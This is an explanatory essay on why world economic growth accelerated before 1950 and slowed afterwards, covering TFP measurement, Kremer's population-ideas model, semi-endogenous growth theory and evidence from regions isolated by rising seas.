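# Population, Researchers and the Slowdown in Economic Growth since 1950

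## What sped up before 1950, and what slowed after it?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that people produce. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. It sped up over thousands of years, with long reversals. By the 1960s the world economy was growing at about 5 percent a year, but it has grown more slowly since.

One explanation for the long acceleration in growth starts with population. More people find more ideas, such as a better plough, a vaccine or a way to run a factory, and any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output allowed more people to survive and find more ideas. This population-ideas loop needs population to grow faster as output rises. That stopped happening in the twentieth century, because families in richer countries had fewer children.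 Growth may have slowed, then, because too few people were looking for new ideas. If so, AI systems able to do researchers' work could matter a great deal, since their number would not depend on births.

Anyone testing this explanation has to settle first what slowed, and when. Several different things did, at different times.

### Output, productivity and the frontier

Gross world product (GWP) is the total output of the world economy in a year, after correcting for inflation. It equals population times output per person, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of two others:

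growth of GWP ≈ growth of population + growth of output per person

The approximation works well for the 1960s. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) puts growth in that decade at 2.0 percent a year for population, 3.0 percent for output per person and 5.2 percent for GWP. The first two rates add up to 5.0 percent. The remaining 0.2 points come from rounding and from the product of those two rates, which the sum leaves out.

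Part of the growth in world output per person happens at the frontier, meaning the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person. The rest is catch-up, as poorer countries adopt methods that already exist elsewhere. Only growth at the frontier depends on new discoveries. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2016) follows the usual practice of using the United States to represent the frontier over the last century.

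Output per person can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ideas. People may work longer hours, or more of them may take jobs. Labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, removes those effects, but it still rises when a firm simply buys its workers more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) removes that too. It is the part of output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In the usual formula,

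Y = TFP × K^α × H^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, H is labour (counting skills as well as hours), and α, a number between zero and one, is the weight on capital. Statisticians measure everything except TFP and get TFP as what is left over. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), for example, US private business outside farming produced 2.6 percent more in 2025 using 1.7 percent more combined labour and capital. That left TFP growth of 0.8 percent, after rounding.

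Total factor productivity (TFP) is the best available proxy for the growth of ideas, but it is an imperfect one because it is a leftover that includes whatever the other measurements miss. New technology raises TFP, but so does moving workers from badly run firms to well-run ones, and errors in counting capital can raise it too.

### Growth rates from antiquity to 2026

The table gives average growth in percent per year. The world figures up to 1995 are calculated from De Long's population and output figures. For later years, GWP growth is based on the estimate in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Population growth after 1995 is calculated from De Long's figure for 1995 and the figure of 8 billion for 2022 in Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023).

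| Period | World population | Gross world product | US output per person | US TFP, labour-augmenting | US TFP, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – | – |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| 1500–1800 | 0.25 | 0.37 | – | – | – |
| 1800–1900 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 (1870–1929) | – | – |
| 1900–1950 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | – | – |
| 1950–1975 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 (to 1973) | 3.2 (1948–73) | – |
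| 1975–1995 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 (from 1973) | 0.8 (from 1973) | – |
| 1995–2007 | 1.2 (1995–2022) | 3.7 (2000–19) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 (from 2000) |
| 2007–2019 | as above | as above | – | 1.1 (to 2013) | 0.6 |
| Latest | 0.9 | 3.1 (2026 forecast) | – | – | 0.8 (2025) |

The two TFP columns are in different units. The Bureau uses the standard measure. Jones uses "labour-augmenting" units, which also include the growth from extra capital that firms accumulate because technology has improved. If α is one third, this makes the growth rate 1.5 times the standard one. Figures within a column can be compared safely, but comparing Jones's 3.2 with the Bureau's 0.6 would greatly exaggerate the slowdown.

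The latest GWP figure is the International Monetary Fund's forecast, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The World Bank (2026) expects only 2.5 percent growth for the same year. Much of the gap arises because the Fund values each country's output at local purchasing power, which gives more weight to fast-growing countries such as India.

The early figures are much less reliable than the late ones. De Long inferred output per person before 1820 from the speed of population growth, so the first rows of the GWP column are not independent of the column beside them. Roodman's first figure, for 10,000 BCE, is 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 each. He also quotes the compilers of a standard set of population figures, who admit that the numbers for earlier periods are hypothetical but say they rarely made them up without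 any basis.

The broad pattern is clear despite large errors in the estimates. Before 1800 the two world columns nearly match, because extra output mostly went to supporting a larger population. The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy* estimates that average income rose about 50 percent between 1000 and 1820, while population grew fourfold. GWP growth also sped up. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) estimates that it first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the next took about five hundred.

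An economy growing exponentially keeps the same percentage growth rate and doubles at regular intervals. Before 1950, the world economy came closer to hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The fit was imperfect, since world output fell by almost a fifth between 1100 and 1300 in De Long's series.

### Three slowdowns

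Writers on "the slowdown" often run together three events that differ in date, in place and in the thing that slowed.

**GWP stopped accelerating in the 1960s and 1970s.** By De Long's more conventional estimates, it grew 4.6 percent a year in the 1950s, 5.2 in the 1960s, 3.8 in the 1970s and 3.2 in the 1980s. He prefers another series, which adds a large and admittedly arbitrary allowance for new kinds of goods. Growth rates in that series are higher but also peak in the 1960s.

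The sum from earlier shows where the drop came from. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, population growth went from 2.0 to 1.8 percent a year, while growth of output per person went from 3.0 to 1.4. So output per person accounts for more than four fifths of the fall in GWP growth. Having fewer extra people each year did little damage directly. If slower population growth was an important cause, it must have worked through something else, such as the supply of ideas, and probably with a delay. World population growth peaked in 1963 at 2.3 percent, according to Our World in Data, and children not born after 1963 cannot have been missing from laboratories ten years later. (In the countries where most research took place, admittedly, birth rates had begun falling long before.)

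A single bad decade could have been one more historical reversal, so Roodman fitted a model of accelerating but randomly disturbed growth to the data up to each date, then checked whether the next observation fell where the model predicted. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were surprisingly high, while all four since 1990 were low. World growth stopped falling and settled between 3 and 4 percent, helped by rapid catch-up in China and elsewhere, but it has weakened lately. In January the World Bank (2026) judged that the 2020s were on course to be the weakest decade for world growth since the 1960s.

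**Productivity growth in rich countries fell after about 1973.** The fall is clearest in the US record. In Jones's accounts for private business, output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and then by 1.6 percent a year until 1995. The contribution of capital rose slightly, and so, by the 1990s, did the contribution of education and other changes in the workforce. The whole slowdown was therefore in TFP growth, which fell from 3.2 percent a year to 0.8. Jones describes the causes as "much debated but not convincingly pinned down". Growth in output per person slowed less, from 2.5 to 1.8 percent a year, partly because the share of Americans with jobs grew as women entered paid work.

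**Productivity growth fell again after about 2005.** It had recovered from 1995 to 2007, when labour-augmenting TFP grew by 2.2 percent a year as firms took up computers and the internet. On the Bureau's standard measure, TFP growth then fell from 1.3 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 0.6 percent in 2007–2019. The 2008 financial crisis explains some of this slowdown, but perhaps not all of it. Some economists date the slowdown's start to 2003, which is why many growth economists treat it as more than the after-effect of a recession.

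TFP growth has since picked up a little, to 1.0 percent a year over 2019–2025, but it is still unclear whether the slowdown is over. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of fast and slow growth to estimate the chance that the US was in a fast period at the end of 2025. The estimate was 57 percent based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on TFP.

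### Two percent a year for 150 years

By contrast, US output per person grew at a nearly steady 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2014, rising from about $3,000 to more than $50,000 in constant dollars. The Great Depression cut output per person by almost a fifth in four years, but by 1939 the economy was passing its old peak. Growth averaged 2.06 percent a year from 1900 to 1950 and 2.16 percent from 1950 to 2007, so these averages show no slowdown.

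Growth accelerated earlier at the frontier. In the historical estimates Jones uses for Western Europe and the United States combined, output per person grew by 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900, and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. So the big speed-up at the frontier was largely over by the early twentieth century, at least half a century before GWP growth peaked. In the meantime, world output kept accelerating because population growth was still rising and poorer countries had begun to catch up.

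A good theory therefore has to explain a long period of steady growth as well as the slowdowns. If research drives growth, the steadiness is more surprising than the slowdowns, because the number of researchers rose many times over during that period. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) plots US TFP growth since the 1930s against research effort, the number of people (or their equivalent) working to find new ideas. Research effort climbs steeply while TFP growth stays level or declines.

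### What "fewer researchers" could mean

That comparison rules out one version of the idea that growth slowed for lack of researchers. But people who blame "fewer researchers" may mean any of three things, and the evidence bears on each differently. In what follows, R stands for research effort.

The words may have their everyday sense, that R itself fell, so that fewer people were looking for ideas in 1980 than in 1960. This is wrong for the period since 1950.

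They may mean that research effort, R, kept rising but at a slower percentage rate. In semi-endogenous growth theory, long-run growth in output per person is proportional to growth in research effort. If a country's research effort grew by 5 percent a year for some decades and then by 3 percent, its growth in output per person would eventually fall by two fifths, even though the number of researchers rose every year.

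Or they may mean that R fell behind the path that continued acceleration would have needed. Research effort growing at a steady 5 percent for ever would fail this test, because hyperbolic growth in output needs inputs whose own growth rate keeps rising. Almost any real history fails it too. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population data and jokingly predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Measured against that curve, the world was bound to run short of researchers at some point, so the useful question is why it left the curve when it did.

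The shortfall against an accelerating path is the natural candidate for explaining why GWP stopped speeding up. It explains much less about the slowdowns of 1973 and 2005, when productivity growth at the frontier fell below a rate it had already sustained. Research effort can explain those two only if its growth slowed by enough, and early enough, to account for the fall in TFP growth.

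## How could a larger population make growth speed up?

A researcher's discovery can raise the incomes of people who have never heard of it. Jones (2021) explains why by comparing a computer with a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same program, which has to be written only once.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Economists call a good nonrival if any number of people can use it at once, as they can a spreadsheet program. Jones illustrated the idea in a lecture by contrasting an apple, which can feed only one person in a room, with calculus, which everyone there can use. Romer (1989) built a theory of growth on this property in *Endogenous Technological Change* and later won a Nobel prize for the work.

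Nonrival ideas need not be free. Romer (1990) distinguishes rivalry from excludability, which is an owner's ability to stop other people from using a thing. Patents and secrecy make many ideas partly excludable, which is why firms pay for research. A patented drug formula is still as nonrival as calculus, because the same formula could be used to treat a billion patients as easily as one, even if the patent limits who may use it.

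Because ideas are nonrival, a company can make twice as many phones by building a second, identical factory with as many workers as the first, without designing the phone again. Likewise, an economy can double its output by doubling its machines and workers while its stock of ideas stays the same. If the stock of ideas grows too, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

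Income per person depends on the number of machines per person, but on the total stock of ideas, because everyone can use the same idea. Suppose 1,000 farmers on one island find one useful improvement a year, and 2,000 farmers on another find two. The farmers on the larger island are no cleverer, but each of them can use both improvements, so their methods improve twice as fast. If the farmers made ploughs instead, the larger island would have two ploughs for 2,000 people and the smaller island one for 1,000, so the larger island would have no advantage.

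The claim that more people means more inventors is older than Romer's theory. Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, assumed for illustration that 0.05 percent of any population are geniuses. A population twice as large then contains twice as many, provided schooling and equipment keep up. Kuznets expected the output of knowledge to rise by even more than that, because discoveries in chemistry help physicists and biologists, and because creative people seem to do better in densely populated cities. He admitted that the argument was "clearly venturesome". Simon (1980), in *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size*, reached a similar conclusion from a model in which potential inventors come across, by chance, things that might prompt an invention.

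Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that the cost of inventing something does not depend on how many people will use it. Jones (1998) acknowledges in *Growth* that Edmund Phelps published a growth model in 1966 with results much like those that economists rediscovered in the 1990s.

A rival view holds that population growth leads to invention by creating a need for it. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), Boserup concluded that farming communities are unlikely to change their methods until population growth forces them to. They then adopt techniques that yield more food per acre but often require longer hours. Her argument depends on population density, whereas Kuznets's depends on total population. Boserup's view therefore predicts invention on a small, crowded island, while Kuznets's predicts it on a large, half-empty continent.

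In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer objected that if need drove invention, rising incomes should have weakened the effort to invent. But over most of history, incomes and the pace of technological change rose together. This objection is strong for the last few centuries but weaker for the period before 1800, when incomes rose so slowly that need can hardly have eased. Both mechanisms may well have operated then.

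### Kremer's model, step by step

Kremer's own three-part model combines the supply of inventors with Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until it has used up any gain in income.

The first part is production on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · p^α

Here Y is output, A is the stock of ideas and p is population. The exponent α lies between zero and one. (It is the exponent on labour in this formula, and has nothing to do with the weight on capital that the same letter stood for in the formula for TFP.) Because α is below one, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Dividing by population gives income per person:

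y = A / p^(1−α)

Better ideas raise income and crowding lowers it. Kremer sets α at two thirds, which leaves one third as the share of land. He considers one third a generous figure for land, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half of the crop. With land's share at one third, doubling the population without new ideas would cut income per person by about a fifth.

The second part is the response of population. There is some level of income, ȳ, at which births just match deaths. Above it population grows, and below it population shrinks. Economists loosely call this level subsistence, although it may lie well above the edge of starvation and may differ between societies that want different numbers of children. In the basic version of the model, population adjusts at once, so income is always at ȳ. Setting y equal to ȳ and solving for population gives

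p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

and, in terms of growth rates,

growth of p = (growth of A) / (1−α)

With α at two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in ideas supports 3 percent more people. The improvement first raises income by 1 percent, and crowding fully cancels that gain once population has grown by 3 percent.

The third part is invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and that an invention improves existing methods by a given percentage. So ideas grow at a rate proportional to the number of people:

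growth of A = g · p

where g is the inventiveness of an average person. Putting the last two equations together yields

growth of p = g · p / (1−α)

In this model, the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so a population of 4 billion grows at four times the rate of a population of 1 billion. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it requires both nonrival ideas and Malthusian population limits. A Malthusian population would grow exponentially if technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, and would level off at the number the land could feed if technology did not improve.

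Suppose that g/(1−α) equals 0.5 percent a year for each billion people, close to the 0.52 that Kremer estimated from world population data. A population of 1 billion then grows by 0.5 percent a year. At that constant rate it would double in 139 years, but because the rate rises with population, reaching 1 percent at 2 billion, it doubles in 100. Growing from 2 to 4 billion takes 50 years, and from 4 to 8 billion takes 25. After t years the population in billions is 200/(200−t). The table compares this path with that of a population that also starts at 1 billion but keeps growing by 0.5 percent a year.

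| Years from start | Population with the loop (billions) | Its growth rate (% a year) | Population at a fixed 0.5% a year (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 175 | 8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 187.5 | 16 | 8 | 2.6 |

For the first century the two paths are hard to tell apart, especially with data as rough as those for early populations. Then they diverge sharply. The formula gives an infinite population in year 200, and von Foerster and his colleagues got their date in the same way.

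No real population can follow such a path to the end, because there is a limit to how fast people can have children. World population doubled from 2 billion around 1930 to 4 billion in the mid-1970s, which is close to the 50 years in the example. But the next doubling took nearly 50 years, until 2022, instead of 25. In a fuller version of the model, Kremer lets population respond to income with a delay and lets birth rates fall once people are rich enough, which stops the acceleration.

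In the basic model, income per person never rises, however many ideas people find. Only population and total output speed up, and they grow at the same rate. This describes the world before 1800 reasonably well, but not any period since.

One objection is that some of the most populous countries of the twentieth century, such as China and India, were poor and produced few inventions. Kremer responds by letting each person's inventiveness depend on income. If a country's population jumps for some outside reason, such as a new taste for large families, crowding makes everyone poorer, and poorer people may invent less. But total invention would fall only if inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. If production uses capital as well as land, Kremer's illustrative figures raise that threshold to the seventh power. Over centuries, the problem does not arise in the model, because population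 grows only after ideas have improved, so there are more people but each has the same income and is as inventive as before.

A fall in population can therefore raise incomes in the short run but slow their growth in the long run. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, gives the example of the Black Death. When plague killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, the survivors had more land each and their wages rose. In the model, the plague also slows the discovery of ideas because fewer people are left to discover them. Anyone who looked only at the century after the plague would conclude that a smaller population raises incomes.

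### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's assumption that the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of people looking for them is hard to reconcile with growth in the modern period. It implies that multiplying the number of researchers should multiply the growth rate. Romer's model and the other leading models of the early 1990s had the same feature. In these models, a steadily growing population would make the growth rate itself grow exponentially. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrial countries contradicts this prediction, and he changed Romer's model to fit that record.

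The change was to the idea production function, the equation that gives the growth of ideas from research effort and from the ideas already found. In the notation of Jones's 2021 paper it is

growth of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is research effort and A is measured in suitable units.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Two laboratories looking for the same drug will probably not find two different ones. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is 3/4, the value Jones chose as reasonable in the 1999 paper, they produce about 1.7 times as much growth as before. λ could also be above 1 if researchers help each other more than they hinder each other, as Kuznets believed.

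The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, where "harder" refers to percentage improvements. Suppose A is 100 and a team of fixed size adds 1 to it each year, so growth is initially 1 percent. When A reaches 200, the team must add 2 a year to keep growth at 1 percent.

- If it does add 2, β is zero. This is the assumption in Kremer's basic model and in Romer's.
- If it adds more than 1 but less than 2, β is between zero and 1. Earlier discoveries help the team, though by too little to keep the percentage up.
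- If it still adds 1, growth has halved and β is 1.
- If it adds less than 1, β is above 1, perhaps because earlier researchers took the easy discoveries.

(Many papers, including Kremer's and most of Jones's, use φ, which equals 1−β.)

Leaving land aside for now, income per person is proportional to A^σ, where A is the stock of ideas and the exponent σ (sigma) determines how much a given increase in A raises output. Ideas have no natural unit, so economists often measure them by their effect on productivity and set σ to 1.

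The long-run growth rate now follows in a few lines. For ideas to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the idea production function must stay constant. R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

so that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

Income per person grows σ times as fast as A. And if the share of the workforce in research stays the same, research effort grows at the same rate as population, n. Therefore

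growth of income per person = γ · n, where γ = λσ/β

An economy that starts away from this path moves towards it. If ideas grow faster than (λ/β) times the growth rate of research effort, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the increase in research effort, and growth slows. If ideas grow more slowly than that, growth speeds up.

This is semi-endogenous growth theory. Growth is "endogenous" in the theory because it comes from people's own research, whereas older models assumed growth without explaining it. It is only "semi-endogenous" because the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the theory takes as given.

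A numerical example shows how this model differs from the ones it replaced. Let λ and σ be 1 and β be 2, so that γ is one half. If population and research effort both grow by 2 percent a year, income per person grows by 1 percent. Suppose research effort then stays constant for ever. Growth falls to 0.5 percent after 50 years and to a third of a percent after a century. In his lecture, Jones compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay in the same place. In Romer's model, the same constant research effort would have kept growth at 1 percent for ever.

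Suppose instead that research effort suddenly doubles, because a government persuades twice the share of workers to become researchers, and then goes back to growing at 2 percent a year. The example ignores the loss of ordinary workers. Income growth jumps from 1 to 2 percent a year. The difficulty of finding ideas then rises faster than before, and growth drifts back towards 1 percent. Income ends up about 41 percent higher than it would have been, but it grows no faster. Economists call this a level effect. The faster growth can take a long time to fade, and in this example growth is still 1.3 percent after 35 years. A country can therefore grow faster than its long-run rate for decades by moving more people into research, and someone living through those decades might think the faster rate was permanent.

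Jones argues that improving the quality of researchers cannot substitute indefinitely for increasing their number. Schooling makes researchers more productive, perhaps twice as productive after 20 years, but the next generation, with the same 20 years of schooling, is only as productive as the last. For quality to keep rising by a constant percentage, the amount students learn per hour would have to increase in proportion to how much their parents knew. Jones finds essentially no evidence that this happens.

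Critics can fairly ask why the theory assumes exponential growth only for population. Jones replies that people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their number, so a constant percentage rate is the natural starting point. Nothing similar makes the output of ideas proportional to the stock of ideas, as β = 0 requires. This argument supports the mathematics better than it supports any forecast, because if couples have two children each, population growth (n) is close to zero, and in the theory so is long-run economic growth.

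In the late 1990s, several economists who disliked that conclusion built models that avoid it. In these models, a larger population makes a greater variety of products. If the number of researchers and the number of products both double, each product gets as much research as before, and productivity grows steadily even without population growth. Jones's 1998 paper shows that this result requires variety to grow exactly in proportion to population. If variety grows more slowly than population, research per product rises and growth accelerates again. If it grows faster, research per product falls, and population growth is once more the only lasting source of growth. The models also assume that β is exactly zero within each product line, so they could be right only if two separate coincidences held.

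### One equation, two kinds of history

The same idea production function can produce both the acceleration before 1950 and the steady growth at the frontier afterwards. The difference between the two periods is how population responds to ideas.

Take the Malthusian world first. New ideas feed more people, so income stays at ȳ. With land back in the picture, income per person is A^σ / p^(1−α), and it can stay constant only if A^σ rises in step with p^(1−α). In other words, A moves with population raised to the power (1−α)/σ. If a constant share of people look for ideas, the idea production function becomes

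growth of A ∝ p^λ · p^(−β(1−α)/σ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Population growth is a fixed multiple of the growth of A, so it follows the same rule. The first term is the help from having more people. The second is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. The growth rate rises with population whenever the first term outweighs the second, which a little rearranging turns into

γ > 1−α

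Jones describes this in the 1999 paper as a race between technical progress and the fixed supply of land. If γ is larger than land's exponent, growth accelerates. If the two are equal, population grows at a constant rate, and if γ is smaller, population growth slows down. In the last two cases people keep finding ideas and population keeps rising, but an industrial revolution never happens. Nonrivalry therefore makes growth accelerate only if its effect is strong enough to outweigh crowding.

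The basic model, with β at zero, passes this test easily, and so does a version in which λ, β and σ are all 1 and α is two thirds. Population still grows hyperbolically in the second version, but more gently. Its growth rate is proportional to p^(2/3) instead of p, so each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before instead of half as long.

Jones's 2021 paper puts β at roughly 3 for the modern American economy if λ is 1. With σ at 1, that makes γ one third, the same as the share Kremer gave to land, so the acceleration disappears. The loop can therefore explain ancient history only if ideas got harder to find more slowly in the past, or if land's share was below a third. The second is plausible enough, since Kremer considers a share as low as a tenth when production also uses capital.

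Kremer tried to find one set of values that fit both eras. He assumed productivity growth of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent for modern economies, and population growth proportional to population for ancient ones. Solving the two resulting equations gave β = 0.6 and λ = 1.2. These values fit both eras by construction and depend on round numbers, so they are better read as proof that a single equation can fit both eras than as measurements. A λ above 1 also means that researchers gain more from the presence of other researchers than they lose by duplicating each other's work, whereas Jones's value of 3/4 implies the opposite.

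Kremer argued that existing ideas leading to new ones could not easily explain the speed-up without an effect from population. If population size does not matter (λ = 0), the growth rate of the stock of ideas, A, has to rise with the cube of A to reproduce the history of population. A doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but nothing close to that happened. The explanation could still hold if existing ideas strongly helped produce new ones until recently and then stopped doing so. Kremer thought this odd, because modern inventors rely far more on systematic science than tinkerers did.

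Now let population growth depend on other things, such as how many children couples want, instead of on the food supply. A new idea still raises output, but the gain stays in people's pockets and no longer adds to the number of future inventors. Research effort grows at whatever rate population does. The growth of ideas settles at (λ/β)·n, and income per person grows steadily. With land in the model, each extra person also thins out the land available to everyone else, so the long-run rate is slightly lower than γ·n:

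growth of income per person = (γ − (1−α)) · n

The quantity in brackets also determined whether growth accelerated in the Malthusian world. When it is positive, more people mean faster and faster growth under Malthusian conditions, and steadily rising incomes once birth rates no longer depend on income.

The correction for land looks small for rich economies. Eden and Kuruc (2023) found that the gain from more innovation outweighs the loss from having fewer natural resources per person. They rely on the share of world income that goes to the owners of natural resources, which is low and has shown no trend over recent decades even though world population doubled. If resources were becoming a serious bottleneck, that share would probably be growing.

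Growth can go from accelerating to steady even if researchers are equally good at their jobs in both cases, with the same λ and β. It is enough that higher output no longer makes the number of researchers grow faster.

### Why Belgium can grow without more Belgians

Countries with fast-growing populations do not get rich fastest, though it might seem that they should if growth depends on population growth. Kuznets noticed as early as 1960 that differences in population growth did little to explain why income grew faster in some countries than in others.

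The theory does not imply that they should, because ideas cross borders. Kuznets called knowledge "transnational in its application". The R in the idea production function is the combined research effort of all the countries that learn from one another. If a country with a thousandth of the world's researchers doubles their number, world research effort rises by 0.1 percent. With γ at one half, income eventually rises by 0.05 percent, in the neighbouring countries as much as in the one that trained the researchers. Growth in Luxembourg and Singapore, to use Jones's examples, does not come from the ideas of their own few researchers.

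Kremer compares Belgium with Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belgium has fewer people, but it uses technologies invented by at least as many people as Zaire does. It is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use other people's inventions. Romer likewise warned that a large population is not sufficient for growth. In his model, growth depends on the stock of human capital, meaning trained ability, and joining world markets speeds growth up.

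Even a long delay in the spread of ideas does not change this. If a country adopts every idea 30 years late while the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, its income will be only about 55 percent of the frontier's, but it will grow by the same 2 percent. If it shortens the delay, it will grow faster for a while, but this catch-up growth depends little on its own birth rate. A high birth rate may even slow the country's growth, since more people must share its land and machines while nearly all its new ideas come from abroad.

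Comparing the birth rates and growth rates of modern countries is therefore a poor test of the population-ideas loop. For a better test, Kremer looked for societies that could not learn from each other at all, such as peoples whom the sea had cut off for thousands of years.

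## How good is the evidence that population drove growth before 1950?

Kremer's comparison of isolated peoples was the second of his two tests. The first used the population of the whole world, because he reasoned that useful techniques, such as making iron tools or keeping dogs, spread almost everywhere over thousands of years.

### A million years of population

Kremer gathered estimates of world population for 38 dates. The first is one million BCE, with 125,000 members of *Homo erectus*, whom he counted because they made tools. The last is 1990, with 5.3 billion people. The figures from 10,000 BCE to 1900 come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. The dates mark off 37 periods, the longest lasting 700,000 years and the shortest ten. For each period he compared the average growth rate with the population at the start. The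 best straight line through the 37 points was

growth of population (% a year) = −0.002 + 0.524 × population (billions)

Population grew about 0.52 percentage points faster for each extra billion people. The slope is twenty times its standard error, and the constant is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as the basic model requires. The R² is 0.92, so the line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population, the slope would have been zero and the constant positive.

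Kremer repeated the test on only the years after 200 BCE, for which the *Atlas* could draw on Roman and Chinese censuses. He also repeated it with other population series, by John Durand, Edward Deevey and Colin Clark. In some versions he gave long periods more weight, because growth over a single decade is more erratic than growth over a thousand years.

| Data | Periods | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
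| Main series, from 1,000,000 BCE | 37 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Main series, from 200 BCE | 27 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Main series, weighted | 37 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| From 200 BCE, weighted | 27 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Durand, from 1 CE | 5 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Deevey, from 1,000,000 BCE | 10 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Clark, from 14 CE | 18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Growth also rose with population within Europe, China and India separately. The fit was weakest for China (R² of 0.30), where the Mongol conquests cut the population from 115 million to 86 million in the thirteenth century.

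The straight line assumes that growth is exactly proportional to population. When Kremer instead estimated the power of population from the data, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, where 1 means proportional. He advised treating these estimates with caution because the data were barely enough to tell one value from another.

### Five places that the sea cut off

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between some parts of the world. For the next eleven thousand years or so, the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had almost no contact with each other. If these places began with the same techniques and the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger ones began with more potential inventors. Kremer's model then predicts that by 1500, just after Columbus, the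 larger places would have had better technology and denser populations.

The ranking matched the prediction. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, as were Tasmanians, who lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and handled stone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

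The last column below shows the densities the model predicts for 1500 when the inventiveness of an average person is set so that the prediction for the Old World matches its actual density exactly.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
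| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

The model roughly matches the near-standstill in Australia and Tasmania, but it predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. Matching the Old World also requires population growth to rise by 3.4 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the slope in the world data. Kremer could shrink both gaps by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BCE and by treating Africa south of the Sahara as a separate region, but the evidence lies mainly in the ranking, and the numerical fit adds only weak support.

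Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with population, the chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in technology by land area was 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120. Those odds assume that land area could affect technology only through the number of inventors. But a larger landmass also tends to have more species of wild plants and animals, some of which can be farmed. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, used the number of farmable species in each region to predict when its people began farming, and found that an earlier start led to better technology thousands of years later. Land area could therefore predict technology in 1500 even if extra inventors had made no difference. Land quality also differed, since more than half of Australia is desert.

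The comparison between Tasmania and the mainland is the cleanest of the set. The two populations were in contact until the sea rose, and most of Tasmania has better rainfall than most of Australia, so poor land cannot explain the Tasmanians' simpler tools. They even lost some skills. Archaeologists have found that they once made bone tools and later stopped. The loss suggests that a small population has trouble keeping its techniques. This is a different process from a large population inventing more, but it also favours large populations.

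Five cases are enough to cast serious doubt on the idea that technology advances at the same pace everywhere, but they cannot separate the effect of having more inventors from the other effects of having more land.

### How many people were alive in the year 1?

The most damaging criticism of the world regression concerns its data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades before Kremer's article. Other guesses are very different. For 4000 BCE, the *Atlas* gives 7 million people, while Deevey gives 86.5 million. In Deevey's series, population grows more slowly in the four thousand years after that date than in the four thousand years before it. These different series yield nearly the same slope (0.52), but that is less reassuring than it looks because they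 share the same modern surge in population.

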